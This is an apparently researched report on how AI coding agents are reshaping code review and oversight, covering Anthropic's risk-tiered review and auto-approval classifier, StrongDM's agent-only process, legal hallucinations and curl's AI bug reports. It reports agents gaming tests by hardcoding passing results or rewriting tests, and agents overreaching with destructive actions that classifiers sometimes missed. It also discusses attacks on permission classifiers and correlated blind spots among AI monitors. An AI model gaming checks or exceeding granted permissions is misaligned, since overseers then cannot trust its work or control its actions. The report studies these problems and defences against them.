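*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood what a change was meant to do without following every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 22% said their organisations tracked the defects that reached users, so most had little evidence of how well their reviews worked.

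CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies conclude that their reviewers can't cope. It has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much code people still review by hand, so the 82% figure for manual review is less suspect than the 45% who called review capacity their biggest bottleneck. But the 82% is hard to reconcile with the firm that He and colleagues analysed, where people reviewed 68% of pull requests and commented on 21%. That firm may have been unusual, and some survey respondents may have been developers who read their own agent's code, a form of manual review that doesn't involve a colleague.

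The software company Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers in October 2025. It reported that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar sells tools for checking code and recruited some respondents from its own user community.

The gap between 96% and 48% is less damning than it sounds. "Not fully" trusting code can mean anything from slight doubt to deep distrust, and few programmers would fully trust anyone's code, including their own. A developer who checks nine changes out of ten does not "always" check. The question was also about what developers do before they commit code, so it measures their own checks and not review by colleagues. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, 76% of developers said they could not verify AI-written code fast enough.

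Developers may also misjudge how they review. The 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) mostly said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but they described largely the same checks for both.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational company, conducted in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare the present with the time before AI wrote code, 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said they did so less often. Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%. Yet 78% of those asked about AI's help with reviewing said it had improved the quality of their reviews. Both answers could be accurate if AI makes each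 hour of reviewing more productive but the amount of work grows even faster. Developers who used AI for reviewing had at least as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't.

About 9% of the invited developers answered this survey, and those who were struggling with reviews may have been more likely to respond. But most of the researchers work at Microsoft, and they were not trying to sell a review product.

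### Reviewers who can't keep up, and authors who pass on their work

Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know how practitioners explain these changes. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and had a language model label passages in a random sample of 3,100. They then used the labels to build a map of 67 causal claims, largely by hand.

Most accounts of why reviewers check less carefully begin with the volume of code. Agents write it faster than people can read it, so reviewers skim, and some tire of the work and stop caring. Other practitioners say that tidy, conventional-looking code makes reviewers less suspicious. Some point out that nobody can explain why an agent wrote something the way it did, so the reviewer has to guess its purpose before judging whether it works. Several of these causes may reinforce one another. A reviewer who skims learns less about the program, which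 makes the next change harder to judge, so she may skim that one too.

These are opinions, many of them from enthusiasts or vendors, and Agarwal and colleagues offer the map as claims to test. The records from He and colleagues' firm fit the explanation based on volume. AI-labelled pull requests drew slightly more comments than others of the same size by the same author, but they should have drawn fewer if tidy code had been the main reason for weaker review. The habituation results fit either explanation.

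Reviewers can fall behind because there are too many changes and because authors leave them work that authors used to do themselves. Developers told Newman and colleagues about people who submit code they have not read, then pass each review comment to an agent and send back whatever it produces. One reviewer complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". In the survey, 49% said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain a change, and 26% said less common.

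An author's own check matters even if the reviewer works as carefully as ever. Suppose a set of changes contains ten errors. The author fixes five before submitting the changes, and the reviewer catches 60% of the rest, so two errors escape. If the author stops checking, the reviewer receives all ten and, at the same detection rate, misses four. The reviewer also has to find and explain six errors instead of three.

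It is less clear how often authors do this. The survey found no significant change in how often reviewers saw problems that the author should have caught, and developers were less likely than before to feel that authors disrespected their time. Newman and colleagues mostly chose interviewees for their heavy review loads, so the interviews may make the problem look more common than it is.

The two problems need different solutions. A team with more sound changes than it can review could add reviewers or ask for fewer changes. Extra reviewers would do little about authors who don't read their own code, and might even encourage the habit. Newman and colleagues recommend, among other things, that authors run their changes through an AI review and fix the problems it finds before asking a colleague to review them.

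### Was human review already shallow?

Some programmers reply that there was little careful review to lose. The firm that He and colleagues analysed approved about half its pull requests without a human comment even before its target. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 projects and reported that 62% of approvals contained no words, 8.5 percentage points more than in the same projects in early 2022. More than half of approvals were therefore probably wordless before coding agents existed. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the changes they approve, which gives it a reason to stress how little they read, but the high starting figure weakens the case for blaming AI.

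Older research also describes most of the complaints now made about AI. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites studies in which reviewers found fewer defects in large changes and were more likely to miss defects when rushed. Agents have worsened both problems by making changes larger and reviewers busier.

There is some evidence that weaker human review has done little visible damage. At the firm He and colleagues analysed, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly as human review declined. Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that experts went through the production incidents in their study and apparently concluded, in hindsight, that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. He and colleagues warn that their measure of undone changes misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. AI reviewers were also checking 84% of the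 firm's pull requests by then, up from 19%, and may have caught errors that people would otherwise have found.

Human review did have some value, though. Fagan's slow, formal inspections caught most of the known errors in one program. For ordinary code review, Agarwal and colleagues cite research linking greater participation in review to better software. That link doesn't prove that review improved the software, since well-run projects may do more of it. No study described here measured the detection rate of ordinary reviewers before and after agents arrived, so we don't know how far it has fallen.

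Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 10% of them faulty, and its reviewers catch only 20% of the faulty ones. Eight faulty changes get through. If the team then makes 310 changes a month with the same error rate, and its reviewers catch only 10% of the faulty ones, about 28 get through. At the old detection rate, about 25 would still get through. So if review was as weak as its critics say, most of the increase in escaped errors comes from the amount of code, and restoring the old standard of review would prevent few of them. Lowering the error rate or finding a better check would help much more.

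This reasoning treats all errors as equally serious. Reviewers who approve most changes without comment may still read risky ones closely, and catching one serious fault could matter more than catching dozens of small ones. If a heavier load makes them skim the risky changes too, the loss could be large even though they previously caught only a small share of errors on average.

Besides catching errors, code review gives developers a chance to mentor colleagues and keep up with how the program works. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% said that reviewing a colleague's code felt less like an opportunity for mentoring than it used to, and 19% disagreed. Fewer, 43%, said review had become less useful for keeping up with how the program works, and 38% disagreed. One developer who had built an agent to help him review said he was reluctant to let it run by itself because reviewing was his main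 way of understanding what was happening in the product.

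## Software teams that replace human approval with automated checks

Some teams have responded to the surge in code changes by deciding which ones people no longer need to review. The Claude Code team at Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it does this. The team keeps its program separate from the company's main codebase, where changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

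### How a change gets to users

Wang and colleagues prefer to judge a change by asking what could go wrong with it and which check, human or automated, would catch the problem. They consider it a mistake to judge it by whether a person has read it.

The first checks come before anyone submits the change. Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent then reads the change without having seen the session that produced it.

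Submitting the change starts more checks, including tests on several kinds of computer, and a single test failure blocks the change. Claude agents search for bugs, other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the author sees those that survive the vote, ranked by severity. A separate AI review covers security problems. An unresolved finding from either review also blocks the change.

A classifier then estimates the risk of the change, which determines whether no one, one person or two people must approve it. This is called risk-tiered review. Changes to some parts of the program always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer paddo (2026), lists billing, the program that installs updates on users' computers, and the files that control the automated tests. Those last files need particular protection because anyone who could alter them unseen could switch off other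 checks.

Approved changes join a queue, where the tests run again on the newest version of the program because two changes that each work alone may fail together. New features usually start behind a flag, a switch that can turn them off without removing their code. Anthropic's employees get the new version first, then customers who chose early updates, then everyone else. If something breaks, the team can turn off the flag or undo the change.

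Agents also handle much of the work between review and approval. Osmani (2026) writes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that when a reviewer finds a problem, an agent has often corrected it by the time the author returns. This spares the author an interruption, but she may never think about the problem herself. In one case, agents put a pull request through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

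The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. Code review used to mean that a second person looked at the code, but the team no longer expects this for most changes. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long changes wait for them. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it has moved human time from reviewing to repairs instead of saving it.

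Anthropic now sells tools for working this way. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that in the week of 24 November 2026 the company launched a trial version of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests. It includes a policy file where teams set how many people must approve a change. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such a policy can let changes through with less scrutiny than a team expects. If the policy requires one person's approval, the author may count as that person, and if it requires none, a bot's change can go in without anyone having seen it. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because permission to approve does not start a review, so the team has to require one separately. *AI in the PR review loop*, Anthropic's guide for customers, describes a stricter arrangement in which the AI's findings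 are advice and a person responsible for the affected part of the program must still approve the change.

### What reverts leave out

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts could still have risen. For example, if the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, reverts would have risen from 50 to 60.

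The new review process may not account for all of the drop in the rate. The team may have had better models by September, or split its work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the number of changes and lower the share that went wrong. The team also published its figures on 15 October, only a few weeks after September's changes were merged but months after June's. September's changes therefore had less time to cause trouble, which would make that month look better unless the team counted only reverts made within a fixed time after each merge.

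The revert rate also depends on how a team repairs its mistakes. The Claude Code team sometimes fixes a faulty change with a further change, or turns off the faulty change's feature flag, and neither counts as a revert. If the team made more of these repairs over the summer, the revert rate would have fallen even with as many faults as before.

Some faults cause no visible trouble for a long time. Anthropic described one when it introduced its AI reviewer in March: an old bug in the storage software TrueNAS that silently wiped encryption keys whenever the system synchronised. The reviewer found the bug only because someone was changing the code next to it, and until then nothing had prompted a revert.

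The figures are therefore good evidence that the team avoided a surge in visible failures while merging twice as many changes. They are much weaker evidence of what human reviewers would have caught. The team could find that out by having people review a random sample of the changes that the classifier had rated as needing no human review.

### StrongDM's ban on human review

In July 2025, three engineers formed a team at StrongDM, whose software controls who can use a company's computer systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) set out the team's rules the following February, which forbid people to write or review code.

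The team first relied on tests, but the agents took shortcuts. An agent told to make a narrow test pass could write code that always returned "true". Because the tests were stored with the program, an agent could also rewrite a test so that faulty code would pass.

The team therefore wrote scenarios, which described how a user would complete a task with the software from start to finish, and often kept them outside the program's files. A language model judged the results. The team used "satisfaction" to mean the share of runs, across all scenarios, that would probably satisfy the user.

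Suppose 950 of 1,000 runs work, and the model wrongly passes 20 of the 50 failures. The satisfaction score is then 97%, although the true figure is 95%. The score also doesn't show whether the failures follow a pattern. If most failures occur when a company tries to remove a former employee's access, the software has a serious security hole despite its high score.

The agents also built imitations of the outside services that StrongDM's software works with, including Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations and test failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the real services.

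The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed by the imitations. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) asks how anyone can prove that software works if agents write both the software and its tests. Hiding the scenarios makes cheating harder, but two agents can still make the same mistake. If one agent misreads Okta's documentation when writing the software, and another misreads it the same way when building the imitation, the software will pass every scenario and then fail with the real Okta.

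StrongDM has a partial defence against this. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, aimed to make them fully compatible with popular public code libraries that programmers use to connect to the real services. Those libraries came from outside the team, so they could expose a misunderstanding that the team's agents shared, at least in the functions the libraries use.

McCarthy suggests that teams spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. Willison estimates this at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. McCarthy gives no figures for faults or security incidents, so his account doesn't show whether the software is more or less safe than code reviewed by people.

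Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* asks who would be liable if such a product failed because of an error no person had seen. Liability might fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. The commentary argues that the law assumes somebody looked at the work. StrongDM could truthfully tell a customer how it tests its software, but no industry standard defines a good enough satisfaction score. A confident seller might offer a warranty based on its test results, though insurers cannot yet price one.

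The commentary also criticizes sellers of AI-built software for still using the old contracts, which disclaim almost all responsibility for faults. But sellers used the same disclaimers when people reviewed the code, so human review never gave customers much legal protection. Human review was more useful after a failure, because somebody could explain how the code worked. At StrongDM, people still choose the specifications and scenarios, so a customer could reasonably blame them for failing to test something important. Explaining why the code failed would be harder, and the commentary warns that engineers who no longer read code may lose that ability.

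### Approving what an agent does

Teams also have to decide how closely to supervise an agent while it works. Claude Code used to require the user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Enterprise customers still had to turn it on themselves at that point. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

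In Claude Code, a classifier now blocks actions that would destroy something, be irreversible or reach outside the user's own systems, and allows the rest. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Many users had effectively given up approving individual actions before the default changed. They rejected only 3% of permission prompts, compared with 39% of Claude's plans. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were very broad, such as one that allowed any Python program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had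 at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

For these users, the new default added a check. The automated mode ignores their broadest rules, which would otherwise let commands run without the classifier checking them. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written when the feature was optional, acknowledges that someone who read every prompt carefully would arguably be worse off.

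That post describes a test on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted, mostly by going too far to finish a job. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. The classifier also wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

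Anthropic later improved the classifier with the help of Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which devised artificial attacks. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when a change affects important live systems.

The main evidence for the new default was the experiment in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. But users had chosen their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relied on another AI model to judge how serious the harm was, and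 flagged sessions are not typical.

OpenAI introduced a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions using the feature stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the AI reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Anthropic treats its users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many click without reading, yet OpenAI's reviewer assesses every request it gets and approves a higher share.

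Automating approval of actions can also add to the backlog in code review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automated mode produce about 25% more pull requests. These customers may have been more productive to begin with, but if the mode caused any of the difference, their colleagues have more changes to review.

### Experienced users intervene differently

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the results. New users let Claude work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is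 one stretch of work by Claude.)

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, because she can refuse the next step when prompted. An experienced user lets Claude continue and interrupts when something looks wrong.

That fits the figures, but more interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. In 32% of interruptions, users gave Claude technical information or corrected it. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Sometimes users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. People who have used the product 750 times are also a select group, since those who disliked or distrusted it may have stopped using it long before. And because Claude Code asked for approval by default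 at the time, new users may have approved each step only because they hadn't yet found the setting that turned this off.

Interrupting also works only if the user notices a problem in time. She can stop a long rewrite halfway through, but a command may delete a database before she has read it. Claude's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds.

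In software that other companies had built on Claude, the study found some form of human oversight in 87% of actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes were probably harder to spot. Anthropic nevertheless argued against laws that would require a person to approve every action, saying that this slows people down without necessarily improving safety.

### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

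Claude writes most of the Claude Code team's code and, as paddo points out, all the AI reviewers in the team's process are Claude too. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, adding more Claude reviewers may not help catch it. The conventional tests and the gradual release don't depend on Claude's judgement in the same way, although Claude may have written some of the tests.

A model can still catch many of its own mistakes when asked to look for them. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes an experiment with 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical checking program had proved insecure. When the researchers gave each piece back to the model that had written it, the models recognised 70 of them (79%) as insecure. Because all the code was insecure, the experiment can't show how often the models would have raised false alarms about secure code.

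To see what Claude misses, paddo looked through five weeks of his own records. In 51 cases, a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude, and in 29 of those it found a serious bug. He calls this a signal rather than a benchmark. One large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29, and some bugs had entered the code between the two reviews. A second review by Claude might also have found many of the same bugs, but he had no comparable set of such reviews.

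Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews by the same model with pairs by different models, using 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The mixed pair may have beaten the two Claude reviews mainly because GPT-5.4 was better at finding these errors. Song matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors automatically and did not check the matches by hand.

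The two models tended to miss the same errors. Claude's review found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If each model had missed errors independently of the other, the two reviews together would have found about 96, but they found 85.

Review by a different model can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models solved 116 programming problems, then a second model read each solution and submitted a final version without running it.

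| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it corrected three wrong ones but broke 13 right ones. When Claude reviewed its own work, it corrected three and broke three. So on these problems, the reviewer's skill mattered more than whether it was a different model. A team can limit the damage from a weak reviewer by letting it report problems but not rewrite the code. In paddo's process, Claude checks the other models' findings and rejects about a quarter of them. This filters out false alarms, but Claude may also reject a true finding because it doesn't understand it.

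Large panels of AI reviewers are less informative than they look. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges made the same mistakes and found an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated. A standard formula converts n judges with correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

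With the same correlation, a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation may well be higher if the votes in the Claude Code team's process come from copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors than models from different developers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that people may start relying on AI reviewers just as those reviewers begin to miss the same things. Both studies are more than a year old, so newer models may behave differently. The first also relied largely on multiple-choice questions, and errors in code may overlap to a different degree. Models may also be biased reviewers,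 since earlier research that Song cites found that they favour their own text.

Teams can make a reviewer more independent by limiting its input. Anthropic's permission classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a dangerous command approved.

But an AI reviewer can't judge a change without enough information about its purpose, whichever company made the model. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven of the models, including all four versions of Claude, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Each wrong piece had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request, and the models told the two apart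 in 4% to 19% of pairs.

The result applies to reviewers with the information these models had, and the models might have done better if they had known more about each request. The person who asked for a change often does know more, so she may notice that an agent has built the wrong thing even if she is a poor judge of its code, provided she tries out the change before approving it.

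## When a check is brought back

People sometimes resume a check they had let lapse. US courts have been trying since 2023 to get lawyers to look up every case they cite, and some companies and open-source projects have tightened their checks after outages or large numbers of bad submissions.

### Invented cases in court filings

A language model asked for earlier court decisions to support a legal argument sometimes invents them, with plausible names and quotations. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers in June 2023 over a filing prepared with ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about such filings, records ten invented cases in *Mata*.

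Even before lawyers used AI, federal rules held that a lawyer who signs a filing vouches that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. In 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied the lawyer's general duty of competence to AI, but said that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Some courts have since given lawyers less discretion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new rule in one southern state that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

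In 2023, Simon Willison hoped that publicity about the first case would deter other lawyers from making the same mistake. In a 2025 post about Charlotin's list, he called that hope naive. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reports that Charlotin added just over 30 cases in May 2025, about one a day. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that he had 712 by late December, about 90% of them decided that year. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, found 2,184 cases on the list on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The list therefore grew by about five cases a day in 2026.

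### Have the penalties worked?

The penalties didn't end the problem, but we can't tell from the count whether they reduced it. We would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material, and nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted. If the list grows five times as fast while lawyers and litigants use AI ten times as often, that share has halved. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably catch more. And Charlotin lists a filing only after a court has dealt with it, often months later.

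Many of the people on the list are not lawyers. Of its 50 decisions dated from 22 April to 6 May 2026, 28 concerned people who represented themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. Most of the people who represented themselves got a warning or no penalty. Bar associations can't discipline them, and they may never have heard of *Mata*.

A better test would look up every citation in random samples of lawyers' filings from before and after a court introduced a certification rule. This would take fairly little work, since anyone with access to a legal database can check in a minute or two whether a case exists.

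For a lawyer, though, even a cheap check may cost more than the fines she can expect for skipping it. If a brief cites 20 cases and looking up each one takes two minutes at $300 an hour, the check costs $200. If one AI-assisted brief in 20 contains an invented case, and courts catch half of those and fine the lawyer $2,500 each time, never checking costs her an average of $62.50 a brief. Harm to her client and her reputation, or a larger penalty, may still make the check worthwhile. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes how a New York federal judge ended a case with sanctions, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. At the same odds, a payment of that size averages $975 a brief.

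Courts have also held lawyers responsible for work that colleagues prepared. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

Lawyers who buy a specialist tool still need to check its output. Three of the 18 lawyers in the spring 2026 decisions had used products from LexisNexis or its competitor CoCounsel. UNC Law Library cites 2025 research in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

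A lawyer also has to read each cited case to catch false quotations and misrepresented rulings, since these can occur even when the case exists. Eleven of the 18 decisions involving lawyers included such errors. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm.

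Judges can miss invented cases too. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in *Payne v. State* as having relied on AI. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court threw out the trial court's order, and the penalties included a six-month ban on appearing before the Supreme Court.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't complete purchases or see prices, and the company blamed a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, had asked staff to attend a normally optional meeting to discuss recent failures. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

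Amazon replied that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

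Internal documents make the dispute harder to settle. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the Financial Times's finding that a draft for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents until someone deleted the phrase beforehand. She also cites CNBC's report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. NDTV, citing documents Business Insider obtained, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it.

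Both sides could be right about the rule. If two people have to review every change to a critical system, the requirement applies whether or not an engineer used AI. Amazon could then truthfully deny singling out engineers who use AI tools, even though their changes now needed more human review.

Amazon has openly confirmed another human check. Reporters had linked an earlier interruption in its cloud business to its AI coding tool, Kiro. Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions and said that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a colleague to approve access to live systems. Amazon says the incident had little impact, so a company may add a check even when the harm is small.

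Requiring more human approvals does not guarantee that people will review carefully. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that by June Amazon's top security engineer was arguing that human approval breaks down when people have to give it repeatedly.

### Open-source projects that limit what they receive

Companies can order employees to review more code, but open-source projects depend largely on volunteers, and several have instead limited what outsiders may send them. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. It used to pay people who found security flaws. During 2025 its maintainers received many AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg describes one report that cited a function curl doesn't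 contain and a crash that never happened.

curl had first tried milder measures, which failed. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people soon stopped admitting it. It also banned people, but they could open new accounts. On 1 February 2026 it ended the payments and moved security reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne after a month, still without rewards, and Stenberg (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again*.

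Invented reports then almost disappeared. In mid-March, Stenberg thought it too early to judge, but in *ignore the slop* (2026), written in October, he said they had been practically gone since spring. Ending the payments may have helped, since a lucky guess no longer earned anything, but AI models were also improving. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* mentions an informal poll by Stenberg in which dozens of other large projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same shift to better AI-assisted reports. Those projects are unlikely to have all cancelled rewards at the same time, so better models probably explain much of the change.

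The maintainers' workload got worse anyway. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, wrote that a new security report was arriving every 20 hours and that most were good. In one stretch of October there were about ten a day. He says each takes hours to days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones because nobody can dismiss them quickly. At three hours each, ten reports a day would take 30 hours of work.

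So curl changed its rules again. From 26 October it asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, and says that each report will take as much work as before, even if more people share it. The project also cut the number of pull requests a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg says he suspects that some contributors don't understand the changes their agents have written.

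The maintainers still check the findings of AI tools, and with good reason. In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service it had signed up for. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, and that another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

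Other projects have turned work away because of its size. According to Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, the maintainers of the programming language OCaml rejected a 13,000-line AI-generated pull request that was not necessarily bad, because nobody had time to review it.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) collects more of these countermeasures from 1,154 developers' posts on Reddit and Hacker News. One team refused to review pull requests over 500 lines. Others required authors to review their own code first, walk a colleague through it live, or get a second review from another team. Some organisations stated in writing that an author can never shift responsibility for a change to AI. Most of these measures return work to the author, who can do it with less effort than a reviewer who has never seen the code.

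The researchers found the posts by searching for the phrase "ai slop" in September 2025, so they mostly heard from people who were already annoyed. A post can show that a team adopted a size limit, but not whether it still enforced the limit six months later.

### What came before the change

| | Invented citations | Amazon's shopping site | Reports to curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | A judge or opponent can't find the case | Customers can't buy anything | Maintainers waste days on false reports |
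| Person answerable | The lawyer who signed | Engineers and managers in charge of the site | Often nobody, because reporters can change accounts |
| Who could impose a change | A judge | Amazon's managers | curl's maintainers |
| Cost of one check | Minutes to find a case, longer to read it | A second engineer's time | Hours to days |

At Amazon, at curl and in the courts, people could see the failure without looking for it, unlike a wrong total in a spreadsheet. In each case, someone who bore part of the loss also had the power to change the rules. Amazon loses sales when its site fails, curl's maintainers were losing time, and invented citations waste the time of judges, who can punish the lawyer responsible. An outside authority with the power to punish was not essential, since Amazon and curl acted without one.

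Harm may not bring a check back when the people harmed are not the people who decide whether to check. Even after the Horizon convictions, courts in England and Wales still presume that computers work properly. Amazon's wiki incident may be a smaller example of harm without a restored check. If the company's account is complete, it updated its guidance in response to the engineer's mistake but doesn't require anyone to verify an AI tool's advice before acting on it.

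How long a check takes seems to affect the form in which it returns. Courts can demand that lawyers verify every citation because each takes minutes. Checking a report to curl takes far longer, so the project restricted submissions and spread the work among more people. Its maintainers had never stopped checking, and they introduced the limits so they could continue. These patterns are only suggestive, because the cases are few and all of them made the news. Teams that quietly restored a check, or suffered losses and did nothing, are much harder to find.

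### Whether restored checks last

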